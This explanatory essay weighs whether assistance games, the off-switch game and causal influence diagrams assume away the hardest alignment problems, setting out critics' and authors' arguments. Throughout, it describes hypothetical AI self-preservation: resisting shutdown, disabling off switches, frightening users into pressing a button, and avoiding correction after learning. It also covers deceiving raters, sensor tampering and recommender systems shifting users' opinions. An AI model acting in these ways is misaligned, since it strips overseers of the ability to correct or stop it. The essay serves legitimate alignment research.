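# Do assistance games and incentive diagrams assume away the hardest alignment problems?

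## What assistance games and incentive diagrams are, and what critics say of them

Assistance games and causal influence diagrams are two mathematical frameworks for studying whether an AI system will do what people want and accept correction when it does not. An assistance game models an AI that works for a person without knowing at the start what the person's goals are. A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects around an AI system, from which an analyst can work out what the system has a reason to influence. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the best-known assistance games, researchers at DeepMind and Oxford did much of the work on the diagrams, and mainstream AI conferences published both. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, object that the reassuring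 results hold only because the models leave out the dangerous case, an AI that has a wrong picture of human values and resists correction. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander relayed an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky and traced their disagreement to whether the AI could end up with a model of human values that is wrong beyond correction. Alexander thought Russell's arguments made sense if it could not, and Yudkowsky's if it could.

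### Assistance games and CIRL

The usual way to direct a learning system is to write down a reward for it to maximise, but people are bad at writing down rewards. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat the textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and so does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. They propose instead that the robot's payoff be the human's reward, which the robot doesn't know at first and has to infer from how the human behaves.

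In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, described an assistance game as any model in which a human and an AI share the human's goal, but only the human knows that goal at the start. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which he called the simplest base case, has one human and one robot. CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Used naively, that technique produces a robot that watches a person's morning routine and ends up wanting coffee for itself, whereas a CIRL robot makes the coffee for the person.

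A CIRL game has these parts:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each of the two players, the human and the robot;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a reward parameter θ, which fixes what the human wants and does not change during the game;
- a reward function of the state, the two actions and θ, which pays both players the same amount;
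- a prior, meaning a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's actions. The robot treats the human's actions as evidence about θ and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot initially considers two values of θ equally likely, and a person with the first value would take the action it just observed 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a person with the second. The robot's probability for the first value then rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

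In this definition, the true θ is drawn from the same distribution the robot uses as its prior, so the truth is always among the hypotheses the robot can consider, an assumption statisticians call realizability. The robot also has the correct formula for turning θ into reward. Both assumptions matter a great deal for the dispute because people building real systems cannot take either for granted.

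In an assistance game, the shared payoff can give the human a reason to teach the robot, without anyone having to write teaching in as an objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that takes two paperclips as a sign that the human prefers paperclips will make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If the robot responds to one of each by making 50 of each, the human does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 to gain 3.2.

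Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that a planner can treat the two-player game as a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. At least one optimal pair of strategies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than two-player games with hidden information usually are. Any caution or obedience shown by a robot following such a strategy must come from its beliefs, since the strategy's only other input is the state of the world.

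*The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on when an AI should act alone and when it should ask, credits Alan Fern and colleagues with independently introducing assistance games in 2014. Their model treated the human as part of the environment rather than as a player, so it left no room for the human to teach. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system, as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. AssistanceZero helps a player in the building game Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

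### The off-switch game

According to an old argument in AI safety, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, because, in Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when that argument fails. Their model is a one-round assistance game in which the AI is considering an action but does not know its value to the human, U. The AI can act without waiting for the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to the human by announcing the action and waiting for them to allow it or press the off switch.

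Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while the human knows the true value and never makes a mistake.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Deferring has an expected value 2 higher than acting without asking, because the human's veto removes a 10% chance of losing 20. The AI therefore does better to ask, even though it is 90% sure that the action is good.

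This works for any distribution of U. A faultless human lets the action through when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0, case by case. Without the human, the AI has to choose once for all cases, and gets the larger of the average of U and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The gain is never negative, because max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0 in every case, and so its average is at least as large as either average. It is above zero whenever the AI gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This is the basic theorem of the off-switch game, and its logic is that of a standard result in decision theory: free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

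The AI's incentive to defer here comes from the human's judgement, not from the mere existence of a switch. If the human were replaced by a coin that stopped the action half the time, whatever its value, deferring would be worth 3.5, half of what acting is worth. The AI would therefore disable the switch, as it would if lightning controlled it.

The gain from asking depends on how much the AI has left to learn. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through Russell's example of Rob, an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks every value between −40 and 60 is equally likely, booking has an expected value of 10 and asking first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so. If Rob is certain that U is positive, the gain is zero and he is indifferent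 between asking and going ahead. Even a tiny penalty for waiting would then lead him to book without asking.

The theorem rests on quite a few assumptions:

- The AI's payoff really is the human's utility. The theorem starts from a machine that already has this goal and does not bear on how to build one.
- The human knows whether U is positive and acts on it. With a human who errs, deferring can cost more than it saves, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the AI must then be uncertain if it is to leave the switch alone at all.
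- The AI's beliefs about U match the distribution that U in fact comes from.
- The human's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the danger themselves: with another source available, the AI might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.
- There is a single round, and waiting costs nothing.
- The AI maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and receives the human's answer without distortion. Neth drew these out of the proof. An AI that gives extra weight to worst cases, for instance, can rationally refuse free information, and it then has no reason to ask.

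Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left two of the gaps (play over many rounds and errors in the AI's model) to future work. They also acknowledged that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident about what people value, and of little use if it is less confident than it should be.

### Corrigibility

Before the off-switch paper appeared, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had set a wider target. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives that rational agents have by default to resist one. They ask for at least four things:

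1. The AI tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

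An AI that maximises some utility function U may discover that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. It rates its options by U, and switching to U\* would produce less U, so by default it still has a reason to prevent the repair or to hide that one is needed. Soares and colleagues wanted a design in which this incentive never arises, rather than one that adds penalties for acting on it. They argued that a penalty for deception gives the AI a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition fails to cover.

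The off-switch game covers only half of the first condition on this list, the part about being turned off. The AI in the game cannot lie about its plan, its off switch cannot break, and it builds no successors. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "corrigible", which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use simply for an agent that allows itself to be switched off. More recent writing separates corrigibility from accepting shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats deception, repair and the preservation of safety measures as beyond the shutdown problem, and requires only that an AI respond properly to shutdown requests in specified circumstances.

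The reasons for obeying differ too. The AI in the off-switch game accepts a shutdown because the human's pressing the button is evidence that its action was bad. Soares and colleagues want an AI to cooperate with whatever its programmers regard as a correction, including when they correct mistakes in how it interprets evidence about what people want.

### Causal influence diagrams

An assistance game is a proposal for what an AI's objective should be, whereas a causal influence diagram is a tool for examining a proposed objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a graph with no loops, whose arrows stand for cause and effect, and with three kinds of node. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it is trying to maximise, and all other nodes represent facts about the world. No arrows lead out of utility nodes.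 An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before it chooses.

Take a delivery robot. Its decision is which route to drive, and its utility is the number of parcels it delivers in a morning. The route affects how much charge stays in the battery, and the charge affects how many parcels the robot can deliver. The route also affects deliveries directly, through the time it takes. The weather affects deliveries too, and the robot can see the weather but not change it. Finally, the route determines how much noise the robot makes in residential streets, and the noise has no effect on deliveries. The arrows are:

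- route → battery → deliveries
- route → deliveries
- weather → deliveries, and weather → route (an observation)
- route → noise

An instrumental control incentive is a reason for the agent to influence a variable because doing so helps its goal. By the path rule, which Everitt and colleagues proved, such an incentive on a variable X is possible only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The robot may have a reason to manage its battery, which lies on such a path. It has no such reason to influence the weather, because no arrows run from the route to the weather, or the noise, because no arrows run from the noise to deliveries. The robot may still make a great deal of noise as a side effect, and the path rule does not identify such side effects.

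An example with invented numbers illustrates the exact definition behind the rule. The flat route leaves charge for 10 deliveries and time for 9, so the robot makes 9. The hilly route is shorter and leaves time for 12, but charge for only 6, so the robot makes 6. The flat route is therefore best. If the robot took the flat route but the battery had the charge it would have had after the hilly one, deliveries would drop from 9 to 6. This drop means the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the battery. If only the noise were changed to what it would have been on the hilly route, deliveries would stay at 9, so the robot has no such incentive on the noise. The general definition requires expected utility to change in this way under every optimal policy.

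The rule is conclusive only when no path exists, in which case the incentive is absent whatever the quantities are. If a path exists, some quantities that fit the graph would produce the incentive, but the system being analysed might not have it, and the graph alone cannot show how strong it would be. The rule also holds only if the analyst has drawn the arrows correctly.

Everitt and colleagues apply it to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, and the opinions change the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift the opinions, for instance because users with stronger emotions click more predictably. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path from posts to reward through the user's opinions while keeping an incentive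 to show interesting posts, provided the model correctly predicts what the original user would click.

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. A designer can add a node to the delivery robot's graph for whether staff press its stop button. If they press it more often when the route runs past the depot, there is a complete path from route through button to deliveries, and the robot may have a reason to avoid the depot. A designer who sees this in the graph can change the objective before building anything. The two frameworks also overlap formally. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends influence diagrams to several agents and draws CIRL as one of its examples.

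Incentive diagrams take the agent's goal as given. The analyst writes the goal into the utility node, and the conclusions hold for an agent that pursues it. A trained network may have learned a different goal, which would need a different diagram.

### A charge about logic and a charge about history

Critics usually make two complaints together, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The logical objection is that the assumptions exclude the cases that make alignment hard. Soares and colleagues made a version of it in 2015, before either of the Berkeley papers came out. They imagined an AI that is uncertain about its utility function but whose designers told it, in effect, to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. Such an AI would have an incentive to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people by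 turning it off, because its uncertainty covers only the questions that the designers left open. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built formal examples in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an essay from MIRI's side of the debate, adds that an AI that defers only to learn could do better by avoiding shutdown, learning all it can and then acting on the result. Theorems and counterexamples can settle much of this, but not how likely the excluded cases are in a machine that someone might build.

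The historical charge is that academic venues accepted the frameworks because they leave those cases out. Yudkowsky makes a more general version of this charge in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that almost everyone in AI safety is there to work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper claiming success. The charge concerns motives and selection, so no theorem can support or refute it. The relevant evidence would be what reviewers asked for, what they rejected, and whether papers that addressed the hard cases were accepted.

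Some of that evidence exists, but it is weak. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that part of the motivation for the CIRL paper was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015". This suggests that authors left things out to suit reviewers, but he was talking about the limits on how well people can communicate their goals to a machine. He did not say that anyone had chosen an assumption to please a conference. There is also some evidence against the charge. The *Corrigibility* paper, which states the hard case openly and reports that no proposal solves it, appeared at a workshop of AAAI, one of the field's main conferences. Workshops, however, commonly have lower standards for acceptance than the conference itself.

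Either charge could be true without the other. A model might omit the hard part just because researchers in any mathematical field start with the simplest case, even if reviewers have no preference for tidy models. Reviewers might also have favoured tidy models whose assumptions later work relaxed.

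## The critics' case: the hard problems were assumed away

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's essay, on MIRI's website, about why he expects the first very powerful AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he complains that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed. He attributes this to selection and incentives, because someone who can get funding and publications for tractable work has little reason to take up a harder problem and probably fail at it. He also thinks the field can't tell real progress from the appearance of it, so another billion dollars would mostly produce noise.

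The essay does not mention assistance games or incentive diagrams, but the two frameworks assume away several of the hard problems it lists. Yudkowsky responded directly to Russell's defence of assistance games in their Astral Codex Ten exchange.

### What Yudkowsky counts as hard

When people train an AI by rewarding good behaviour, it can raise its reward by doing what they want, but also by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. A high reward is therefore not a reliable sign that an action was good. The off-switch game excludes this problem because its AI cannot mislead the human, who always knows whether the action is good.

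Human raters also make systematic mistakes, which more data won't average out. For example, if raters reliably prefer a confident answer to a correct but hesitant one, the hypothesis that best predicts their ratings will include that mistake, and an AI that learns perfectly from the ratings will learn to sound confident. A CIRL robot avoids this problem only because it starts with a correct model of how a person with each value of θ would behave.

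Yudkowsky also argues that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal about things in the world, as opposed to its sensor readings and rewards. His example in the exchange with Russell was paperclips. Engineers can write a function that scores webcam images and train a system to steer the world until the image scores well, but they don't know how to make it pursue actual paperclips rather than a picture that passes for them. CIRL and incentive diagrams both skip this step, because the modeller writes the goal into the model.

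Finally, accepting shutdown conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. An AI that is good at reaching goals is good at getting around obstacles, and a person reaching for the off switch is an obstacle. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI looked for a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without trying to cause it, and never found one. He and Nate Soares, the lead author of the *Corrigibility* paper, describe the search in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

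Their simplest puzzle is an AI with a button that should switch it from one utility function, U1 (follow the user's instructions), to another, U2 (shut down with few side effects). An AI running on U1 has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, as it would with any change of goal. Combining the two into a single function, which equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the AI expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down. It then gains 6 by preventing the press. If the numbers were reversed, it would gain by frightening the user into pressing the button. The designers could rescale the two functions so that both are worth 10, but if a setback then cuts the value of carrying on to 7, the AI gains 3 by getting itself shut down. Later fixes failed in other ways, and workshops with mathematicians, including an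 International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, produced no good answer.

The failure of that search does not prove that no answer exists, and Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves that the world has put far less effort into the question than into string theory. Their confidence still rests heavily on the search. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), a forum post that reprints parts of the supplement, quotes from memory a sentence in an earlier draft that gave the technical intuitions from this work as the real reason for their strong confidence that the problem is hard. People who did not take part in the work have less evidence to judge by.

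### Safe without correction, or open to correction

Yudkowsky thinks people confuse two projects. One is to build what he calls a sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what people would want on ideal reflection and could therefore safely ignore anyone who tried to stop it. The other is to build a corrigible AI, which does not want exactly what people want but still lets them stop and repair it.

He considers a sovereign out of reach on a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach. He thinks corrigibility is slightly less hopeless, but compares it to training a system that has learned arithmetic to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the training problems but would very probably break on unfamiliar ones. Someone who switches between the two projects can miss how hard both are, by assuming that the AI will accept correction if human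 values prove hard to specify, and that it will have learned the right values by the time it might resist correction.

Assistance games are open to criticism because they seem to offer both an AI that pursues what the human really wants and an AI that defers to the human while it is uncertain what that is. In the exchange in Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky granted that having an AI learn human preferences, instead of programming them in, is progress towards a sovereign, an AI that can safely act without human correction. He denied that it is progress towards an AI that people can shut down. If the rule for learning values is right, nobody needs to stop the AI. If the rule is wrong, the AI learns all that the rule allows and then pursues the wrong result, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown beforehand (the problem of fully updated deference). The designers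 therefore can't use the AI's uncertainty to repair a mistake in the rule, which is the mistake they most need to be able to repair.

### Why researchers might choose easier problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He mostly takes it for granted that researchers favour easy problems over likely bottlenecks to human survival, and tries to explain why.

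Part of his answer is selection. He imagines Alice, who spends a few months on how to get an AI to report what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue against each other so that a human can judge between them. He gets some toy results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but not whether it matters for survival. Over many careers, most of the people who remain are those who, like Bob, chose problems on which they could show progress.

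He also thinks that individual researchers flinch away from hard problems. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI that tampers with its sensors could make its own failures undetectable. She doesn't see how to start on the problem, so she goes back to something easier. She justifies this only afterward, perhaps by making a simplifying assumption and saying the problem would be impossible without it. This is the closest Wentworth comes to the charge against assistance games, though he doesn't name them or incentive diagrams.

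Wentworth acknowledges that his selection argument cannot show that any particular work is misdirected, because the easy problems might still be the right ones. His flinching argument is harder to test. His list of justifications for flinching includes openly admitting to working on an easier version of the problem in the hope of useful marginal progress. By that standard, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' admission that they left errors in the AI's model to future work would count as a symptom of flinching, but so would saying nothing. One reader who reviewed Wentworth's post called it armchair psychologising and argued that much of what he describes is researchers sensibly prioritising tractable problems.

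Two years earlier, Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) had reviewed specific proposals instead. His hard problem was a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. At least nine approaches seemed to him to assume away the key problems or rest on a hope of avoiding them. He judged that about three others, all with MIRI's support, attacked part of the difficulty, and that one or two more might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations. He forecast "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem that was too hard.

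The count is one researcher's judgement. Soares set out most of the plans in imaginary dialogues, and he warned that these probably misrepresented some of the plans. His review doesn't cover assistance games or incentive diagrams. The Stuart who appears in it is Stuart Armstrong, not Stuart Russell.

Still, Soares tests a line of research by asking whether it would solve the problem if it achieved its own stated goals. This test is easy to extend to assistance games and incentive diagrams, and both would fall short of it. If someone generalised the off-switch theorem to many rounds, human error and costly delays, it would still start from a machine whose payoff is the human's utility, and Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to aim a powerful AI even at making as much diamond as possible. A complete theory of incentive diagrams would likewise take the AI's goal as given.

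### The charge in numbered form

None of these critics sets out the whole charge against the two frameworks. Put together, their arguments come to something like this:

1. Logic: an AI with a goal has a reason to stop people changing that goal, unless someone finds a design that removes the reason.
2. Logic: the theorems about deference assume that the AI's payoff is what the human wants and that the truth is among its hypotheses, and incentive diagrams assume that the analyst knows the AI's goal. These assumptions exclude an AI that has the wrong goal and resists correction. Without them the results can fail, as Carey's counterexamples show for errors in the reward function.
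3. History: researchers made these assumptions, and conferences and funders accepted the work, because models with them yield theorems and models without them mostly don't.
4. History: people who worked on the excluded case had little to publish, so they gave up or lost their funding.
5. Misdirected effort: progress on the cases that the models cover brings nobody much closer to handling the excluded one.
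6. Misdirected effort: researchers won't have time to reach the excluded case by degrees, because the first serious failure may be the last.

The critics conclude that the frameworks' success in published papers is not evidence of progress on the problem that matters. Premises 1 and 2 are not enough to establish this, because a theorem that leaves out a case can still help people who work on that case. For instance, the assumptions that Neth identified in the off-switch proof amount to a list of what a designer would have to ensure. Premise 5 therefore needs its own argument, and most of the practical disagreement is about premises 5 and 6.

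There is some testimony for the historical premises. Yudkowsky and Soares recall struggling to get outside grantmakers or journal editors to understand what the shutdown problem was. If they are right, the hard version was poorly received, but because readers failed to understand it, which is different from preferring convenient assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares were also hardly neutral about the work. The papers that conferences later accepted are better evidence.

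The critics also can't object that the models are too simple, because Yudkowsky and Soares defend a toy problem of their own, which they compare to a textbook ball rolling down a perfectly smooth slope. They argue that difficulties in a toy model suggest difficulties in real life, since real-world complications don't make a problem easier. A success in a toy model, however, may depend on what the modeller left out. This is a fair rule of thumb, but simplification can also create difficulties. For example, a ball released on a perfectly frictionless slope slides without rolling, although balls on real slopes roll.

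### Whether small steps can get there

Defenders usually reply that sciences advance by solving a reachable version of a problem and then relaxing its assumptions. Soares had criticised one proposal whose co-author answered that he himself did not see the hard part of alignment clearly, and that attacking it too early might well produce work that missed the point. He preferred to build up knowledge of nearby problems first. Another commenter had designed an agent and proved that it would not try to kill everyone if people set one parameter high enough. The proof assumes realizability, and the commenter considered this and the design's other gaps to be problems for computer science, not philosophy.

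Yudkowsky agrees that science normally works this way. In *AGI Ruin* he says that people could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He objects that nobody will be left to learn from the first failure of an AI able to kill everyone. Researchers can learn from weaker systems only about the problems that appear in them, and he expects that many of the dangerous ones won't. For example, an AI has no real reason to consider overpowering its developers until it could succeed. Researchers can try to provoke such behaviour early, but they would have to guess which problems to provoke and hope that the fixes still work on a far more capable system.

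Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) goes further and argues that work on reachable problems can do harm. In Dai's view, company leaders and officials will hold back an AI only over problems they understand, so solving those speeds up its release while the obscure ones remain unsolved. If so, a theorem that made shutdown look solved could be worse than no theorem. Dai also reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, who worked on training AI from human feedback, that the easier problems may be prerequisites for the harder ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. His argument depends on leaders holding back AI over problems they understand, which one commenter doubted. The Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called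 itself MechaHitler.

Recent experience counts somewhat against premise 6. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He finds alignment easier than expected because people "can fail at it many times and still be OK". David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told the same publication that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), his colleague Evan Hubinger considered most current language models pretty well aligned, but thought researchers had not really faced the problem of overseeing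 systems smarter than themselves.

The critics' theory also allows for weaker systems that behave well, so a few years of good behaviour settle less than they might seem to. Those years have not changed Yudkowsky's mind. In an August 2026 debate with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, Yudkowsky said that current human institutions could not align superhuman AI, and Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

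Even if small steps do work, the ones that work may not include these two frameworks. In Transformer's account, the optimism comes from training on human text, deliberately building misaligned models to study, and using AI to monitor AI. Neither assistance games nor incentive diagrams are among these methods.

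## The authors' case: the formalisms state the problem and do not claim to solve it

Several developers of assistance games answer this charge by saying that critics misunderstand what the games are. They regard an assistance game as a way of writing down the alignment problem, and someone who leaves a case out of a model is not promising that it will never arise. This defence matters more for assistance games, because Stuart Russell has made much larger claims for them, than for incentive diagrams, which Everitt and colleagues offered as an analyst's tool from the start.

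### What Hadfield-Menell says the games are for

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hadfield-Menell what people worried about extinction should not expect from assistance games. Hadfield-Menell answered that the games are primarily an analytical tool. They let a researcher describe a situation in which someone tries to convey a goal to a machine, state the assumptions, and work out what can go wrong. He said that designing a present-day system as the solution to an assistance game would not "meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own". Such a system would have to track its uncertainty about people's goals, and he thought the inference methods of the time could not do this for a machine capable enough to be dangerous. For long-term risk, he saw the models as mainly useful for identifying research worth investing in, especially on how machines estimate their uncertainty about what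 people want.

He illustrates this kind of analysis with an example in which a person moves around a small practice maze while a robot watches. The robot will later act for them in a similar maze. The person could solve the practice maze as well as they can and let the robot infer their goal from that. If nothing in the practice maze matters to them, they could instead use their moves as a code, with left for 0 and right for 1. Ten moves would then pick out one of 1,024 possible goals, and with enough moves the person could describe a goal in any detail.

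The code conveys far more than a demonstration, but only if the robot decodes it as the person intended. If it doesn't, nothing limits how badly the robot can do, and with many codes a small change would make it minimise what the person wants. With a demonstration, the robot only has to assume that people do roughly what they want, which puts some limit on the damage. A designer who just looked for the pair of strategies with the highest payoff could easily choose the code without noticing how fragile it is. The formalism is useful here because it shows that its own best solutions can be fragile.

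Hadfield-Menell also said that his group wrote the off-switch paper partly to translate some ideas from the *Corrigibility* paper into the language of assistance games. At the time, Russell was giving AI researchers talks about existential risk, and the possibility of just turning a machine off kept coming up. His listeners did not recognise that a machine with a task has a reason to preserve its ability to carry out the task. This seemed obvious to the group, and they wanted the paper to make it very clear.

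Filan asked whether it had worked. "Not really," Hadfield-Menell said, but he blamed this on the opponents having moved on rather than on the argument. He thought many of them had wanted to protect research funding, and that by 2021 they had other critics to worry about, who were pointing out problems with existing systems. But he thought the paper and others like it had arguably helped make AI risk less taboo among researchers.

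His account suggests that the off-switch model is so simple because the authors wanted an argument that a sceptic could follow in a few minutes, not because of what reviewers would accept. He said the model was powerful because it was simple enough to explain to non-technical friends. He also said that some of the motivation could not have passed peer review in 2015, but that remark was about the CIRL paper. However, he was describing his own motives about five years later.

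Another participant remembers a more practical purpose for CIRL, which was at least partly to repair a proposed solution. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on a follow-up to CIRL, describes a naive plan that people had in mind at the time, which was to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. According to the retrospective, researchers saw many problems with this plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL to address some of them.

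### What an assistant can do that a reward learner can't

Rohin Shah, who did his PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, made the modest case more bluntly in a forum discussion. He was excited about CIRL because it gave a formal account of assistance over a series of decisions. He saw the paper's algorithm and its results about teaching, such as the paperclips and staples, as examples of what people can do with the formalism. He wrote that these were interesting but certainly weren't striking at the core of AI alignment, and he thought most of CHAI held a similar view.

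For the general benefits, he pointed to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which he wrote with Russell, Anca Dragan and others and later explained on the podcast TalkRL. The paper compares two designs. In a reward learner, one part estimates what the person wants and a separate part acts on that estimate. An assistant does both with a single planner. It treats the person as part of its environment and assumes that they know θ and act accordingly, so it can plan ways to learn more about θ along with its other actions.

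Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the crust is the same for all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie served on time is worth 10, the wrong pie is worth 1, and serving the pie late subtracts 4.

- The robot can guess the filling now. It is right a third of the time, so the expected value is (10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 4.
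- It can wait for Alice, ask her, and only then start baking. The pie is right but late, which is worth 10 − 4 = 6.
- It can make the crust now, ask Alice when she gets home, and then add the filling. The pie is right and on time, which is worth 10.

Only the assistant can carry out the third plan. A reward learner must finish learning before it acts, so it cannot ask a question once it has started on the crust. The assistant can start because it predicts that Alice will answer later. Shah and his co-authors showed that an assistance game amounts to reward learning if it has two phases and the human does nothing but communicate in the first. The benefits therefore come from not separating learning from acting.

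The paper derives two other behaviours. First, an assistant asks only questions that bear on what it is likely to do. A household robot trying to learn all of θ might ask Alice where she would hide if Martians landed, since the answer is part of her preferences. An assistant would ask only if a landing looked likely. Second, an assistant learns from what people do while it is helping them. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl immediately, whereas a reward learner would have to watch her bake one pie before helping with the next.

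Shah acknowledged that the paper sets out a formalism and discusses agents that are optimal under it, without addressing how to build one in practice. (He also doubts that assistance games will work as a solution if powerful AI comes from scaled-up deep learning.) The paper examines whether the optimal agent is what people would want. This is worth checking because, if even a perfect solution to the stated problem were harmful, researchers would need to state the problem differently.

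The three behaviours are good evidence that an ideal assistant would be more useful than an ideal reward learner, but weaker evidence about safety. The robot's plan works because Alice wants one of the three pies and will tell it which. The example doesn't cover a robot that has the wrong idea of what she wants and won't let her correct it.

### The square-root argument

Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten that assistance games only move the difficulty. Designers no longer have to write human values into the AI, but they have to write the rules by which it infers values from behaviour, and they have to get those right the first time. Alexander used himself as an example. He had spent the day writing and rewriting his article, frowning and sometimes cursing the keyboard, and an AI would need a rule for inferring from this whether he wanted to be writing.

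Russell replied with an analogy. Suppose someone who has to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head instead writes down a square-root algorithm and proves it correct. If that merely moves the problem up a level, he said, then so does all of computer science, and the field has never made any progress.

In reply, Yudkowsky granted that this was progress towards a sovereign, though not towards an AI that people can shut down. He reasoned that a rule that could correctly learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, so it is the better thing to look for. But nobody knows such a rule, and he saw no reason to think a programmer could write it in twenty lines of code. He predicted that any rule stated in English would be either too vague to mean anything or one he could show to be lethal.

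Russell's analogy works for the choice of method, but a square root is easier to check than a list of human values. To find the square root of 2, one can guess 1.5, average it with 2 / 1.5 to get 1.4167, and repeat the step to get 1.4142. Multiplying 1.4142 by itself gives almost exactly 2. Anyone can make this check without knowing where the number came from, so it is clear what one would have to prove to show that the algorithm works. Nobody has a comparable check for a list of human values, so designers could have a procedure that runs perfectly and still not know whether its answer is right.

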